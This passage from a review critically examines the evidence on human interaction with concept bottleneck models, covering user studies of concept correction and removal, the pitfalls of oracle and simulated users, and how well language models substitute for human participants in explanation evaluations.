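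The estimates are rough because the items in the studies were not a random sample of the test data. The answer key for the emails is also open to dispute. Language models produced its concept labels, and when two of the researchers labelled the study's emails by hand, they initially agreed on only 74% of the values, compared with 90% for the sparrows. So some of the changes counted as mistakes may have been reasonable readings of the email. The hand labels also gave a lower error count for the sparrow model, with at most two of the six concepts wrong in any photograph it classified correctly.

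Even perfect corrections could have improved the email model only slightly. On the test data, its accuracy rose from 92.3% with its own concept values to 93% with the values from the key. The sparrow model's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%. A test with an oracle is useful because it can show, before anyone recruits participants, that a model has almost nothing to gain from corrections.

The researchers renamed the concepts to make them easier for participants to understand, but this caused another problem that an oracle test could not have revealed. The sparrow model had learned "brown crown", the colour of the top of the head, but participants saw "crested head", which the instructions defined as a small tuft of feathers. "Buff nape", a colour on the back of the neck, became "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who saw no tuft and switched off "crested head" was therefore switching off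 "brown crown" in the model, whatever the colour of the bird's crown.

### The people who never changed anything

When they could change the concepts, 31 of the 87 email participants and 30 of the 86 sparrow participants never clicked a box. The instructions had asked them to correct the concepts even when they agreed with the model's answer. Many participants in the studies by Furby and colleagues also never moved the sliders. A simulated user that corrects every case therefore participates more than people did in any of these studies.

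Bogani and colleagues did not ask people why they left the boxes alone. Some may have missed the model's errors or not thought the effort worthwhile. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also raises the possibility that people study an explanation only when the AI disagrees with them. Participants in that study overlooked an attention test hidden in the explanations, in a task where the AI always agreed with their first choice.

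When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never clicked, accuracy with changeable concepts rose from 83% to 86% for sparrows. The difference between this 86% and the label-only group's 79% was barely significant (p = 0.049). The conclusion that interaction is crucial depends heavily on this comparison.

This is a problem because participants decided for themselves whether to click. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* that selecting participants by what they did after assignment distorts estimates of an effect. People who click may be more careful, and they would then do better with or without the boxes. The label-only group presumably also contains less careful people, but they can't be identified by their clicks because that group has no boxes.

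This distortion could be large enough to explain the result. If the 56 people who clicked scored 86% and the whole group scored 83%, the other 30 scored about 77%. If the label-only group contains the same two kinds of people, also nine points apart, its more careful members would score about 82%. The fair comparison would then be 86% with 82%, the same four-point difference as before anyone was left out.

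Bogani and colleagues accept that self-selection may explain part of the improvement, but argue that it is unlikely to explain all of it, because leaving out the same people in the email study brought no comparable improvement. Their own tables weaken this argument. They report the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with changeable concepts relative to the label-only group:

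| | Everyone | Without people who never clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Sparrows | 1.39 | 1.89 |

The ratio rose by about 23% for emails and 36% for sparrows, as self-selection would predict, though the email increase was not statistically significant.

People who saw the same concepts but couldn't change them are the more relevant comparison for measuring what clicking adds. Even when people who never clicked were excluded, changeable concepts were not significantly better than fixed ones in either study. A safer estimate includes everyone and divides the difference between the two groups by the share who clicked, assuming the boxes make no difference to people who never click them. This gives (83 − 82)/0.65, or about 1.5 points, for sparrows and about zero for emails. Both estimates are imprecise, but neither suggests a large benefit.

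The better results on photographs where people had changed a concept are harder to dismiss. The difference remained among people who clicked at least once, so it wasn't just a contrast between careful and careless participants. But people chose which photographs to change concepts on, and these may have been the ones they had studied most closely. Making the boxes clickable on a random half of each person's photographs would remove this doubt.

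Exclusions for inattention create a similar problem in the sparrow study. The researchers dropped 209 of 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the no-support group and only 9 in the group with changeable concepts. To fill the groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular groups instead of at random. If inattentive people are worse at recognising sparrows, the no-support group's 73% is too high and the study underestimates the benefit of support. Restricting the analysis to the first 400 recruits, whom the researchers had assigned at random, did not change the results.

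### Confidence and trust

Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6. For emails, support made no significant difference to confidence. For sparrows, median confidence was significantly higher with changeable concepts (4) than without support (3). The other groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the comparison with the label-only group again gives no clear evidence that the concepts themselves raised confidence.

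Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the three supported groups in either study. Answers differed on one of the eight trust questions, whether the system could do better than a novice, but only after the researchers left out people who never clicked. On a seven-point scale, the median for emails was 3.5 among people who had changed concepts and 4 in the label-only group. For sparrows, the medians were 4 and 5. Seeing the model's concept errors may have lowered people's opinion of it, or people who already doubted the model may have been more likely to click.

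An exploratory analysis of the sparrow data looked at whether wrong concepts led people to reject a right answer. When people could only look at the concepts, each additional error was associated with 28% lower odds of choosing the right species. When they could change the concepts, there was no such decline. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline itself was not (p = 0.415), so the result justifies another study but does not yet establish an effect on trust.

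### Errors in the key for the bird photographs

Bogani and colleagues used only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were visible, and checked the concept labels by hand. They did this because the standard key assigns the same concept labels to every bird of a species, so it marks a Savannah sparrow's chest as striped even if the bird has its back to the camera.

They describe this as a property of the dataset, but the original annotators labelled each image separately, and Koh and colleagues produced the species-level key by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the two sets of labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found about 82% agreement. Keeping only the labels the annotators were certain about raised agreement to just 84%.

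An oracle that uses species-level labels would mark "striped chest" as present for a sparrow photographed from behind, even though the model correctly found no stripes in the photograph. Any resulting gain in task accuracy would come from information that no one could have supplied by looking at the photograph.

Koh and colleagues' oracle skipped such hidden parts, but the opposite error is more common. In about 64% of the conflicts that Saralajew and colleagues found, the annotator had seen the feature and the key marked it as absent. This can happen when only a minority of a species has the feature, such as one sex. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the example of black terns, which mostly have black underparts in the photographs but sometimes have white ones. Correcting the underparts of a white-bellied tern helps the model only if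 the user enters "black", and a user who honestly enters "white" may push it towards the wrong species.

Treating invisible features as absent doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper tested this on photographs where the model's concepts all matched the key, so corrections should have changed nothing. Setting invisible features to zero raised the error to more than seven times its original level. It would be safer to keep the model's value, or to give users a "can't tell" option that keeps it.

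The species-level key also makes the bird task unusually easy for an oracle. *A Closer Look* reports that correcting every concept reduces the error to 0%, as expected if each species has its own fixed combination of concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels for each image, the best was right only 37.5% of the time. Those labels contain mistakes too, since a single annotator judged each image, so careful observers might do better. But the gap is large enough to put any oracle result on these photographs in doubt.

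Bogani and colleagues checked the photographs by hand, which gave them a sounder standard for judging people's corrections, but their model had still learned its concepts from the species-level labels of the other 198 species. Saralajew and colleagues found that a model trained on such labels often used the bird's head to detect concepts about its body, wings and tail. If the sparrow model did something similar, a participant who looked at the chest and corrected "striped chest" was changing a value that partly depended on the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so the effect on users is unknown.

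### The three conditions for a benefit

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models are more likely to help when users are unsure of the right answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and when users actually interact with them. All three are plausible, but the studies can't separate the effects of the first two. The email study combined a familiar task with vague concepts, while the sparrow study combined an unfamiliar task with clearer ones. Separating the two conditions would require another combination, such as an unfamiliar task with vague concepts. The sparrow model also made more concept errors and had much more room to improve through corrections, which could explain the difference between the studies even if neither condition mattered.

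The two tasks were also about equally hard for people without support, who scored 76% and 73%. But participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers for emails and 12% for sparrows. The email task may have been less familiar than it sounds, because the researchers had removed the sender's address, which people might normally check first.

The third condition, active interaction, has the weakest support because it depends on comparisons in which participants chose whether and when to click. The studies do show that people may not correct concepts even when given a way to do so.

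## Which concepts people name, how many they can use and which they remove

Simulations usually fix the list of concepts in advance, so a program can answer for 112 bird concepts as easily as for six and never has to decide which ones matter. People in user studies recognised fewer concepts as the list grew, and a bird model did worse with the concepts they picked than with random ones. People were much better at removing misleading concepts. In one study they did almost as well as an automatic search, but an attempt to reproduce that study failed.

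### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk. Most of them saw photographs of places such as shops and hotel rooms next to a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked the concepts that were in each photograph. The interface used these answers to compute a score for each of four labels, as a weighted sum of the concepts. Participants then guessed which label the model had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example images for each label instead of concepts.

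| | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's label predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct answers give the model's label the highest score, so an oracle, which recognises every concept, would have predicted every label, however long the list. People's answers pointed to the wrong label more than a third of the time, so the concepts gave them little or no advantage over the example images, which took less time to use.

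It isn't clear why recognition declined. Participants spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with the shortest list and 1.4 with the longest, so they may have started to skim. Longer lists may also contain concepts that are harder to spot, such as "sconce" and "ottoman" in one 37-concept explanation of "bedroom". The recognition figures leave out concepts that people marked as present by mistake.

The often-cited limit of 32 concepts comes from a separate question about preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the one they liked best. Only 6% chose 64 concepts and 21% chose 32, so nearly three quarters preferred 16 or fewer. The limit of 32 is therefore the longest list that a fair number of participants chose. Participants already recognised concepts less well with 16 than with 8. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that developers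 looking for faults in a model might accept longer lists than laypeople.

Bogani and colleagues cite this work as a reason for using only six concepts per task. Models often do better with many more. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) tested lists of different lengths on three image collections and found that accuracy rose until about 300 concepts, although 50 already gave reasonable results. Tests with simulated users would reveal no reason to use fewer than 300.

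### Concepts that are harder to detect than the label

A concept can explain a prediction only if the model can detect it. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well classifiers learn concepts and labels. They used average precision, which averages the positive predictive value over the possible cut-offs on the classifier's score. To make common and rare concepts comparable, they adjusted average precision as if each concept or label applied to one image in 365 for scenes and one in 200 for birds.

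| | Median for concepts | Median for labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

"Bathroom", for instance, scored 43.3%, but the five most important concepts in its explanation scored lower, from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%. A model that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the bathtub.

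The adjustment makes the concept scores look worse than they are, because even a good classifier has a low positive predictive value when a concept is rare. The comparison also favours the labels, because their scores come from networks trained to predict them, while each concept got only a simple linear classifier on top of a network trained for another purpose. Some of the large gap between concept and label scores may reflect this difference in training, although for scenes, using a network trained on scenes made no significant difference.

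Concept definitions also depended heavily on the pictures used to learn them. The researchers used Kim and colleagues' vector method to learn the same 32 concepts from each of two image collections. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular on average. Two models can therefore define a concept called "chair" quite differently, and a user who sees only the name can't tell.

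### Picking concepts from a list

Furby and colleagues cite *Selective Concept Models* for the finding that people identify widely varying concepts in the same images, and that a model does worse with these concepts than with its own. However, the participants chose concepts from a list rather than naming them. Thirty people from Prolific each saw 30 bird photographs and were asked to tick the concepts relevant for predicting the species. They could tick as many as they liked of 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape. People who saw the same photograph differed by 9.6 concepts on average.

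The researchers trained a model that can predict from any subset of the 28 groups, because it also receives a list of which ones are missing. They then compared people's choices with random ones and with those of an algorithm. The algorithm starts with all 28 groups and repeatedly drops the one whose removal leaves the model most certain of its answer for that photograph. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction,

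H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to species y. H is 0 if the model is sure of one species and highest if all of them seem equally likely.

| Concepts used | Algorithm | Random choice | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 71.3% | 53.0% |

With all 28 groups, the model was right 75.3% of the time, so six well-chosen groups were enough. A program could keep the list short for each photograph even if the model has many concepts, but people were bad at choosing the groups.

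Participants often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm seldom chose. They rarely ticked "nape colour" or "under-tail colour", and some had trouble understanding these. General features are easy to see, but many species share them. If 150 of the 200 species had the same shape, knowing it would rule out far fewer species than knowing a nape colour found in only ten. The question may also have contributed to this difference, because it asked which concepts were relevant. Wing colour and belly colour are both relevant, but knowing one may make the other nearly redundant.

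These results measure how useful the concepts were to this model, and a person might identify birds well by starting with the shape. The participants weren't necessarily bird experts. They also decided how many concepts to tick, so the rows in the table may reflect different people and photographs. Even so, the result casts doubt on one assumption in Lage and Doshi-Velez's simulation, which kept only starting features that gave each concept enough weight in the model. If clinicians choose concepts as these participants did, many of their first ideas would fail that test.

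### Removing misleading concepts

Instead of choosing useful concepts, people can look for ones that shouldn't be there. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with a method that adds concepts to an already trained network. It represents each concept by a vector v and computes the concept's value from the network's activations a for an image:

concept value = (a · v) / (v · v)

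A weighted sum of these values then predicts the label. The vectors can come from example pictures or from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so the word "stripes" is enough to produce a vector.

The researchers built nine tasks, each with five labels. In each task, the training pictures for one label had something misleading in common. For example, every keyboard in the training pictures appeared with a cat, so the model learned to treat cats as evidence of a keyboard. The keyboards in the test pictures appeared without cats.

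Thirty volunteers each completed all nine tasks, for a total of 270 edits. The study was aimed at machine-learning practitioners and researchers. For the affected label, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights and removed those that seemed likely to mislead the model on new pictures. They didn't know what the training pictures had in common and saw no accuracy figures until the end. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per task and took 34 seconds to do so.

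A program did the same job in two ways, each time removing as many concepts as the participant had. One version chose at random. The other, called greedy removal, used test data to find the single removal that raised accuracy most, made it, and then looked for the next. The researchers also fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on pictures without the misleading pattern. The average accuracy for the affected label was:

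| | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.0% | – |
| Random removal | 60.4% | −1.6 |
| Participants' removals | 71.9% | +9.9 |
| Greedy removal | 74.0% | +12.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | +20.4 |

Participants achieved 83% of the gain from greedy removal and about half of the gain from fine-tuning, without any test data. All 30 improved the model on average, and eight improved it in every task.

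The results for individual tasks suggest that people came even closer to the greedy program than these averages imply. Four of the nine were:

| Label and misleading companion | Original | Participants | Greedy | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, cat | 52.0% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 98.0% |
| Couch, cat | 68.0% | 75.1% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Television, fireplace | 42.0% | 45.9% | 48.3% | 88.0% |
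| Car, snow | 62.0% | 77.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% |

The couch task accounts for almost three quarters of the total gap between people and the greedy program. The gap in the other eight tasks averages 0.6 points, or less than a third of one picture with 50 test pictures per label.

People also beat the greedy program in three tasks, including the one with cars. This is possible because the program picks one concept at a time and can miss the best combination. The program has information that people lack, but calling it an oracle is a little misleading because it doesn't always find the best answer.

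Removing concepts didn't improve accuracy much for television, whether people or the program chose which ones to remove, whereas fine-tuning more than doubled it. Removal can't teach the model what a television looks like without a fireplace.

Even removing the right concept may achieve little. In a separate experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a program remove the one concept known to be misleading. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points, or by 9.3 when the program also scaled up the remaining weights. Suppose the label "keyboard" has weights of 0.5 for "keys", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.2 for "desk". Removing "cat" cuts the total from 1.0 to 0.7, which puts "keyboard" at a disadvantage against the other four labels. Multiplying the other two weights by 1/0.7 restores the total.

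### The reproduction

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated the work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). They broadly confirmed that the method preserves accuracy and works without labelled concepts, but could not reproduce the benefit of editing. Removing concepts made their model worse, whoever chose them:

| | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
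| Original model | 82.2% | – |
| Random removal | 74.1% | −8.1 |
| Participants' removals | 73.3% | −8.9 |
| Greedy removal | 74.7% | −7.5 |

In their version of the experiment with a known misleading concept, removing it changed accuracy by 0.02 points.

Participants were again close to the greedy program, only 1.4 points below it, but random removal came just as close, so this is little evidence that people chose well. The failure doesn't show that they chose badly either, since the greedy program also did harm. It suggests that this model had little to gain from removal.

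One possible reason is that the reproduction's model was better to begin with, at 82.2% compared with 62.0% in the original study. The figures also aren't directly comparable if the reproduction reports accuracy over all labels. In the original study, accuracy over all five labels was much higher than for the affected label alone, at 76% compared with 52% in one version of the keyboard task. Midavaine and colleagues also say they had to fill in missing details and code themselves.

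On their code page, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recommend the reproduction as "a very detailed study". Furby and colleagues cite it as a repetition of the original and report only the favourable result. They also describe people's removal of concepts as only slightly less effective than fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gained twice as much. The evidence on whether people can repair a model this way consists of one positive study with 30 volunteers and one failed reproduction.

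### Why removal may suit people

In the original study, people did well at removing concepts, whereas the participants who picked bird concepts did worse than chance. The two tasks require different knowledge. People only need to know what a keyboard is to see that "cat" doesn't belong with "keyboard", but to see that nape colour is more useful than shape, they need to know how 200 species differ and what the model's other concepts already cover.

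The removal task was easy in other ways too. Participants looked at only ten concepts, all from everyday life, and their instructions implied that some of these concepts were misleading. Each decision also applied to every picture, whereas a correction may apply to only a single case.

A hospital model would probably be harder to judge. A clinician might see "group psychotherapy" among the reasons for predicting a prescription and not know whether it reflects how ill patients are or only which clinic they attend. The concept may be misleading in one hospital and useful in another, so general knowledge isn't enough to judge it. A clinician who removes every concept that looks odd could discard good predictors.

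### Revising and judging concepts that a machine proposes

Recent methods often use a program to find concepts and then ask people to remove the unwanted ones. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue that removal alone can fail for two reasons. The remaining concepts may still carry information from the removed one, as "sand" might for "beach", or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concept that it can no longer predict well.

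Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the removal. Suppose that a user rejects "water background" in a model that tells waterbirds from landbirds. The program first scores every training picture for water. It then makes a second copy of these data in which it shuffles the bird labels, so that water no longer predicts the bird. A classifier learns to tell the shuffled data from the real data and gives each picture a probability η of coming from the shuffled set. The picture's weight in retraining is

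u = η / (1 − η)

With 100 invented pictures and a perfect classifier, the weights would be:

| | Pictures | η | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land | 5 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on water | 5 | 0.83 | 5 | 25 |
| Landbird on land | 45 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 25 |

After weighting, water is equally common with both kinds of bird, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. Because the weighting makes a few pictures count heavily, the program also alters some of the common pictures, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

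Enouen and Galhotra tested the method with removals chosen by people and by a language model. It raised accuracy on the worst-served group of pictures, such as waterbirds on land, by up to 26% over the original model. Rejecting a single concept therefore has far more effect than in the keyboard study, but a mistaken rejection also does more harm, because the program will train the model to ignore something useful. The user also has to keep or reject a concept for the whole task. In a model that recognises both cats and keyboards, removing "cat" because it is misleading for keyboards would also remove a concept the model needs to recognise cats.

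All of this assumes that a concept's name matches what the model detects. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman and colleagues (2025) re-examined a method that finds concepts inside a network and names them automatically, and found that many of the names didn't fit what the network had responded to. Midavaine and colleagues noticed a similar problem when they highlighted the parts of an image that influenced a concept, as the highlighted area covered the whole object instead of the part the concept named. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP, which supplied the concepts in their user study, is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

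A person who sees only the names can't catch such errors. A dermatologist would have good reason to keep a concept named "blue-whitish veil" in a melanoma model, even if the vector behind the name responded to something else, such as the lighting. A simulated user that goes by the names would make the same mistake, and its answer would be marked correct if the answer key also contained only names. People could notice the error if they were shown the images that most strongly activate each concept. Byrman and colleagues developed a better way of matching names to what the network detects and tested it in a user study. Its concepts were significantly more interpretable, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

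## Language models in place of study participants

A simulated user with an answer key can only handle questions that someone has already answered. A language model can read the same instructions and explanations as a participant and respond to any of them, and thousands of responses cost a few dollars. Researchers have mostly used language models this way to rank explanation methods. The rankings tend to match people's when one method is much better than another, but are less dependable when the methods are close. In two studies that tested both people and language models on the same kind of task, the language models' results were more favourable to the methods being tested.

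### Predicting another model's answers

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen a model's explanations can predict its outputs, including its mistakes. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by asking people to guess a model's label for a photograph. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models make the predictions instead, so that the researchers could compare many kinds of concept-based explanation.

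The models to be explained sort texts. One of them, for instance, assigns short biographies to ten professions. A program finds the concepts by looking for directions in the network's activations, without any human labels, and describes each concept by the five words that activate it most. The test then has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the prompt lists the classes, the concepts and how strongly each concept counts for or against each class.
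2. In the learning phase, it shows 20 texts with the model's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each.
3. In the evaluation phase, the language model predicts the model's answers for 20 new texts. It gets no explanations for these, because they would give the answers away.

The score is the share of the new texts on which the two answers agree. The researchers pick texts so that the model misclassifies half of them, so a participant who puts every text in its correct class scores about 50%.

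In one printed prompt, concept 12 has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and concept 14 has "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Both concepts have a plus sign for the class "dentist", so the model seems to treat Indian names and places as signs of dentistry. An attentive participant who noticed this could predict that the model would mistake some Indian physicians for dentists.

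However, Poché and colleagues opened the prompt with "You are a classifier" and asked for the class of each text, not for this kind of reasoning. In some versions, they also hid the class names, for example by replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", to make the language model depend more on the explanations.

The study ran more than 20,000 prompts through GPT-4o-mini for about $7 and ranked the methods by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which reconstructs the activations by adding parts together, never subtracting them, came first. Sparse autoencoders, designed to explain each text with few active concepts, tied for second with independent component analysis. Treating single neurons as concepts came fourth, and showing no explanation came fifth. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD),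 ranked last, below showing no explanation.

Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, which makes it less likely that the order is a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but all three models could differ from people in the same way. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking. They also found that explanations made no detectable difference when the class names were visible, and suspected that GPT-4o-mini was taking a shortcut.

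### High scores without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, investigated that suspicion. It first repeated the experiment with newer language models, different text classifiers and more datasets. The ranking was broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders now first and principal component analysis and SVD still near the bottom. But the explanations seemed to contribute very little to the scores.

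The language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a task description and the class names, without explanations or any of the classifier's predictions. A score of 70% means they matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because the half of the examples it classified correctly can contribute at most 50 points. They may have matched these errors because a biography that misleads one classifier often misleads another.

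The language models were meant to predict another model's answers, but for film reviews they judged the reviews themselves. Their answers matched the correct label more than 90% of the time, but matched the other model's answer only 45% to 53% of the time. Across all datasets, prompts with and without explanations led to the same answer in 77% to 90% of cases. Concept explanations typically raised the score by one to three points with three of the four language models, but scores fell with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

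The quality of the concepts hardly mattered either. In the task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while SVD produced "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods averaged 71.2%. Explanations helped most clearly where the task was difficult, as in telling anger from annoyance.

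The language model's scores generally fell when the researchers gave it a clearer instruction to "reproduce the classifier's output, even when you would otherwise disagree".

Hiding the class names stops the language model from simply naming the profession but creates another shortcut. The researchers demonstrated this with a deliberately useless explanation, "classes as concepts", in which each concept is just a class name. It links Class_0 to "surgeon", which reveals what the hidden name stands for but not how the model decides. This explanation scored only 0.2 points above no explanation when the names were visible, but it scored highest when they were hidden, 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder.

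The sparse autoencoder gained about 11.6 points over no explanation when the class names were hidden, several times its gain when they were visible. Much of this gain could come from words in the explanations, such as "dentistry", that also reveal the hidden class. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't prevent this, since synonyms would reveal them too.

Poché and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who uses this kind of test:

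- Include many cases that the model gets wrong, so that solving the task differs from predicting the model.
- Include an explanation that only reveals the class names, and distrust a ranking in which it does well.
- Use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report each separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each difference as well as its significance.
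- Choose new or difficult tasks that the language model can't solve from what it already knows.

The language models in both papers had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning. Larger ones might make better use of explanations, but they might also be even better at solving the task without them. People could solve it that way too, since most adults can recognise a dentist's biography. Neither paper included human participants, so the experiments can't show whether people would rely on the explanations more than the language models did.

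### The first attempt to repeat a human study

*ConSim*'s evidence that language models can stand in for people came largely from *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a study by Celar and Byrne with seven language models as participants. The original participants saw an app's decisions about either a familiar question, whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, or an unfamiliar one, whether an unknown chemical was safe. The explanations were either causal, naming what led to the decision, or counterfactual, describing what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases and stated their confidence.

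Adapting the study into prompts required choices that a human study doesn't. People remember earlier cases, so in one version each language model's prompt included its previous questions and answers. In another, the prompt didn't include this history. The language model then couldn't learn from the first 16 cases as it went, so the researchers supplied them as worked examples, with the correct predictions filled in as if the language model had made them. The researchers also had to decide whether to average repeated runs or count each run as a separate participant.

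Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish general alignment, in which language models lead to the same conclusions as people, from absolute alignment, in which they also give similar ratings. They report that the language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but agreement depended on the language model, whether it had a memory and how much its answers varied. This is encouraging for a first attempt. *ConSim* cites it as showing that conclusions from language models "tend to correlate with human studies", but one study is limited evidence for such a general claim.

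### Five human studies with 14 language models

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) provide a much broader test in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five published studies and ran each with 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. They compared how people and the models ranked the conditions, because earlier work suggested that language models often reproduce the direction of an effect but not its size. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

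| Study | Task | Result with people | Mean correlation | Models clearly above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Learn a rule from examples | Counterfactual explanations best, then causal, then none | 0.71 | 11 of 14 |
| Reliance | Judge whether someone earns over $50,000 | AI advice with similar cases best, then no AI, then advice with feature weights | 0.67 | 8 of 14 |
| Engagement | Rate interest in a recommended film | A ranking of six explanations | 0.76 | 13 of 14 |
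| Model improvement | Change a diabetes model's training data | Data and model information together best, then data alone, then model alone | 0.57 | 5 of 14 |
| Loan advice | Rate willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | Less willing when the plan demands more | 0.51 | 14 of 14 |

(The last column counts language models whose 95% interval lay entirely above zero.)

Three of the studies have only three conditions, so without ties the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order gets a positive value half the time. A value of 0.5 means the language model got two of the three pairwise comparisons right. About two of the 14 language models would get the whole order right by chance. Eight did so for teaching, four for reliance and six for model improvement, so there is real agreement, although language models with similar training aren't independent tests.

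The original materials for the loan study were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues wrote 200 new plans and checked whether the language models were less willing to follow the demanding ones. All 14 models were, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. This result reproduces a general tendency in people but not a ranking of explanation methods.

Agreement was least certain for model improvement, the study closest to concept learning with human feedback. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals decided which data a diabetes model should learn from. The language models each got five attempts and were told the diabetes model's accuracy after each one. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus both had a correlation of −0.5, so each got only one of the three comparisons right.

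Several things may have gone wrong. The differences between conditions in the human study were small, and one condition combined the information from the other two. Accuracy was measured on 116 patients, so one more correct prediction raised it by 0.86 percentage points. In a sample of fourth attempts, 19 of the 40 that set a new best did so by exactly one patient. Some language models misread the numbers or their earlier results, but responses with these errors were about as likely as others to set a new best.

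A second reliance task, which again used biographies, also failed, because the language models were so good at naming professions unaided that the explanations had little room to help. Kenny and colleagues moved this task to an appendix. After the fact, they also left one measure of a plan's cost out of the main loan results because it fitted the new plans poorly. Both decisions are defensible and openly reported, but choosing the fairest comparison after seeing the data can make agreement look better than it would in a new study.

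More capable language models weren't consistently better substitutes for people. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus with 0.61. This may be because better problem-solvers need explanations less than people do.

### When the human ranking survives

Kenny and colleagues explain how a language model can get the scores wrong and the ranking right. Let h₁ and h₂ be people's average scores with two methods, where h₁ is higher. Let e₁ and e₂ be the language model's errors, meaning its score minus people's score with the same method. The gap between the language model's two scores is then

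(h₁ + e₁) − (h₂ + e₂) = (h₁ − h₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The ranking survives as long as this is positive, which is guaranteed if

|e₁ − e₂| < h₁ − h₂

In words, the language model's errors on the two methods must differ by less than the human gap. It doesn't matter how large the errors are if they are about the same. Suppose that people score 80% with method A and 76% with method B:

| Error on A | Error on B | Language model's scores | Ranking |
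|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | +12 | A 92%, B 88% | Same as people's |
| +5 | +12 | A 85%, B 88% | Reversed |
| +12 | +5 | A 92%, B 81% | Same, but the gap grows from 4 to 11 points |

In the second row, the errors differ by 7 points and the human gap is only 4, so B appears better. The third row also breaks the condition, but its errors favour the method that people do better with, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

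Errors will often differ between methods because language models and people have different strengths. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants, for example, recognised a smaller share of the concepts on longer lists and predicted the model's label slightly less well with 32 concepts than with 8, a gap of 1.2 points. A language model that handled both lists equally well would gain more from the extra concepts than people did, and even a slight advantage of this kind would be enough to make 32 concepts look better.

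Nobody can check the condition before running a human study, because calculating the errors requires people's scores. The condition explains why a ranking might hold, but it can't be used to confirm a new one in advance. Kenny and colleagues found that more language models reproduced an ordering when the gap in the human results was larger, with a correlation of 0.54 over 26 comparisons. Many of these comparisons share conditions, so the correlation describes a pattern in four studies, not a general law.

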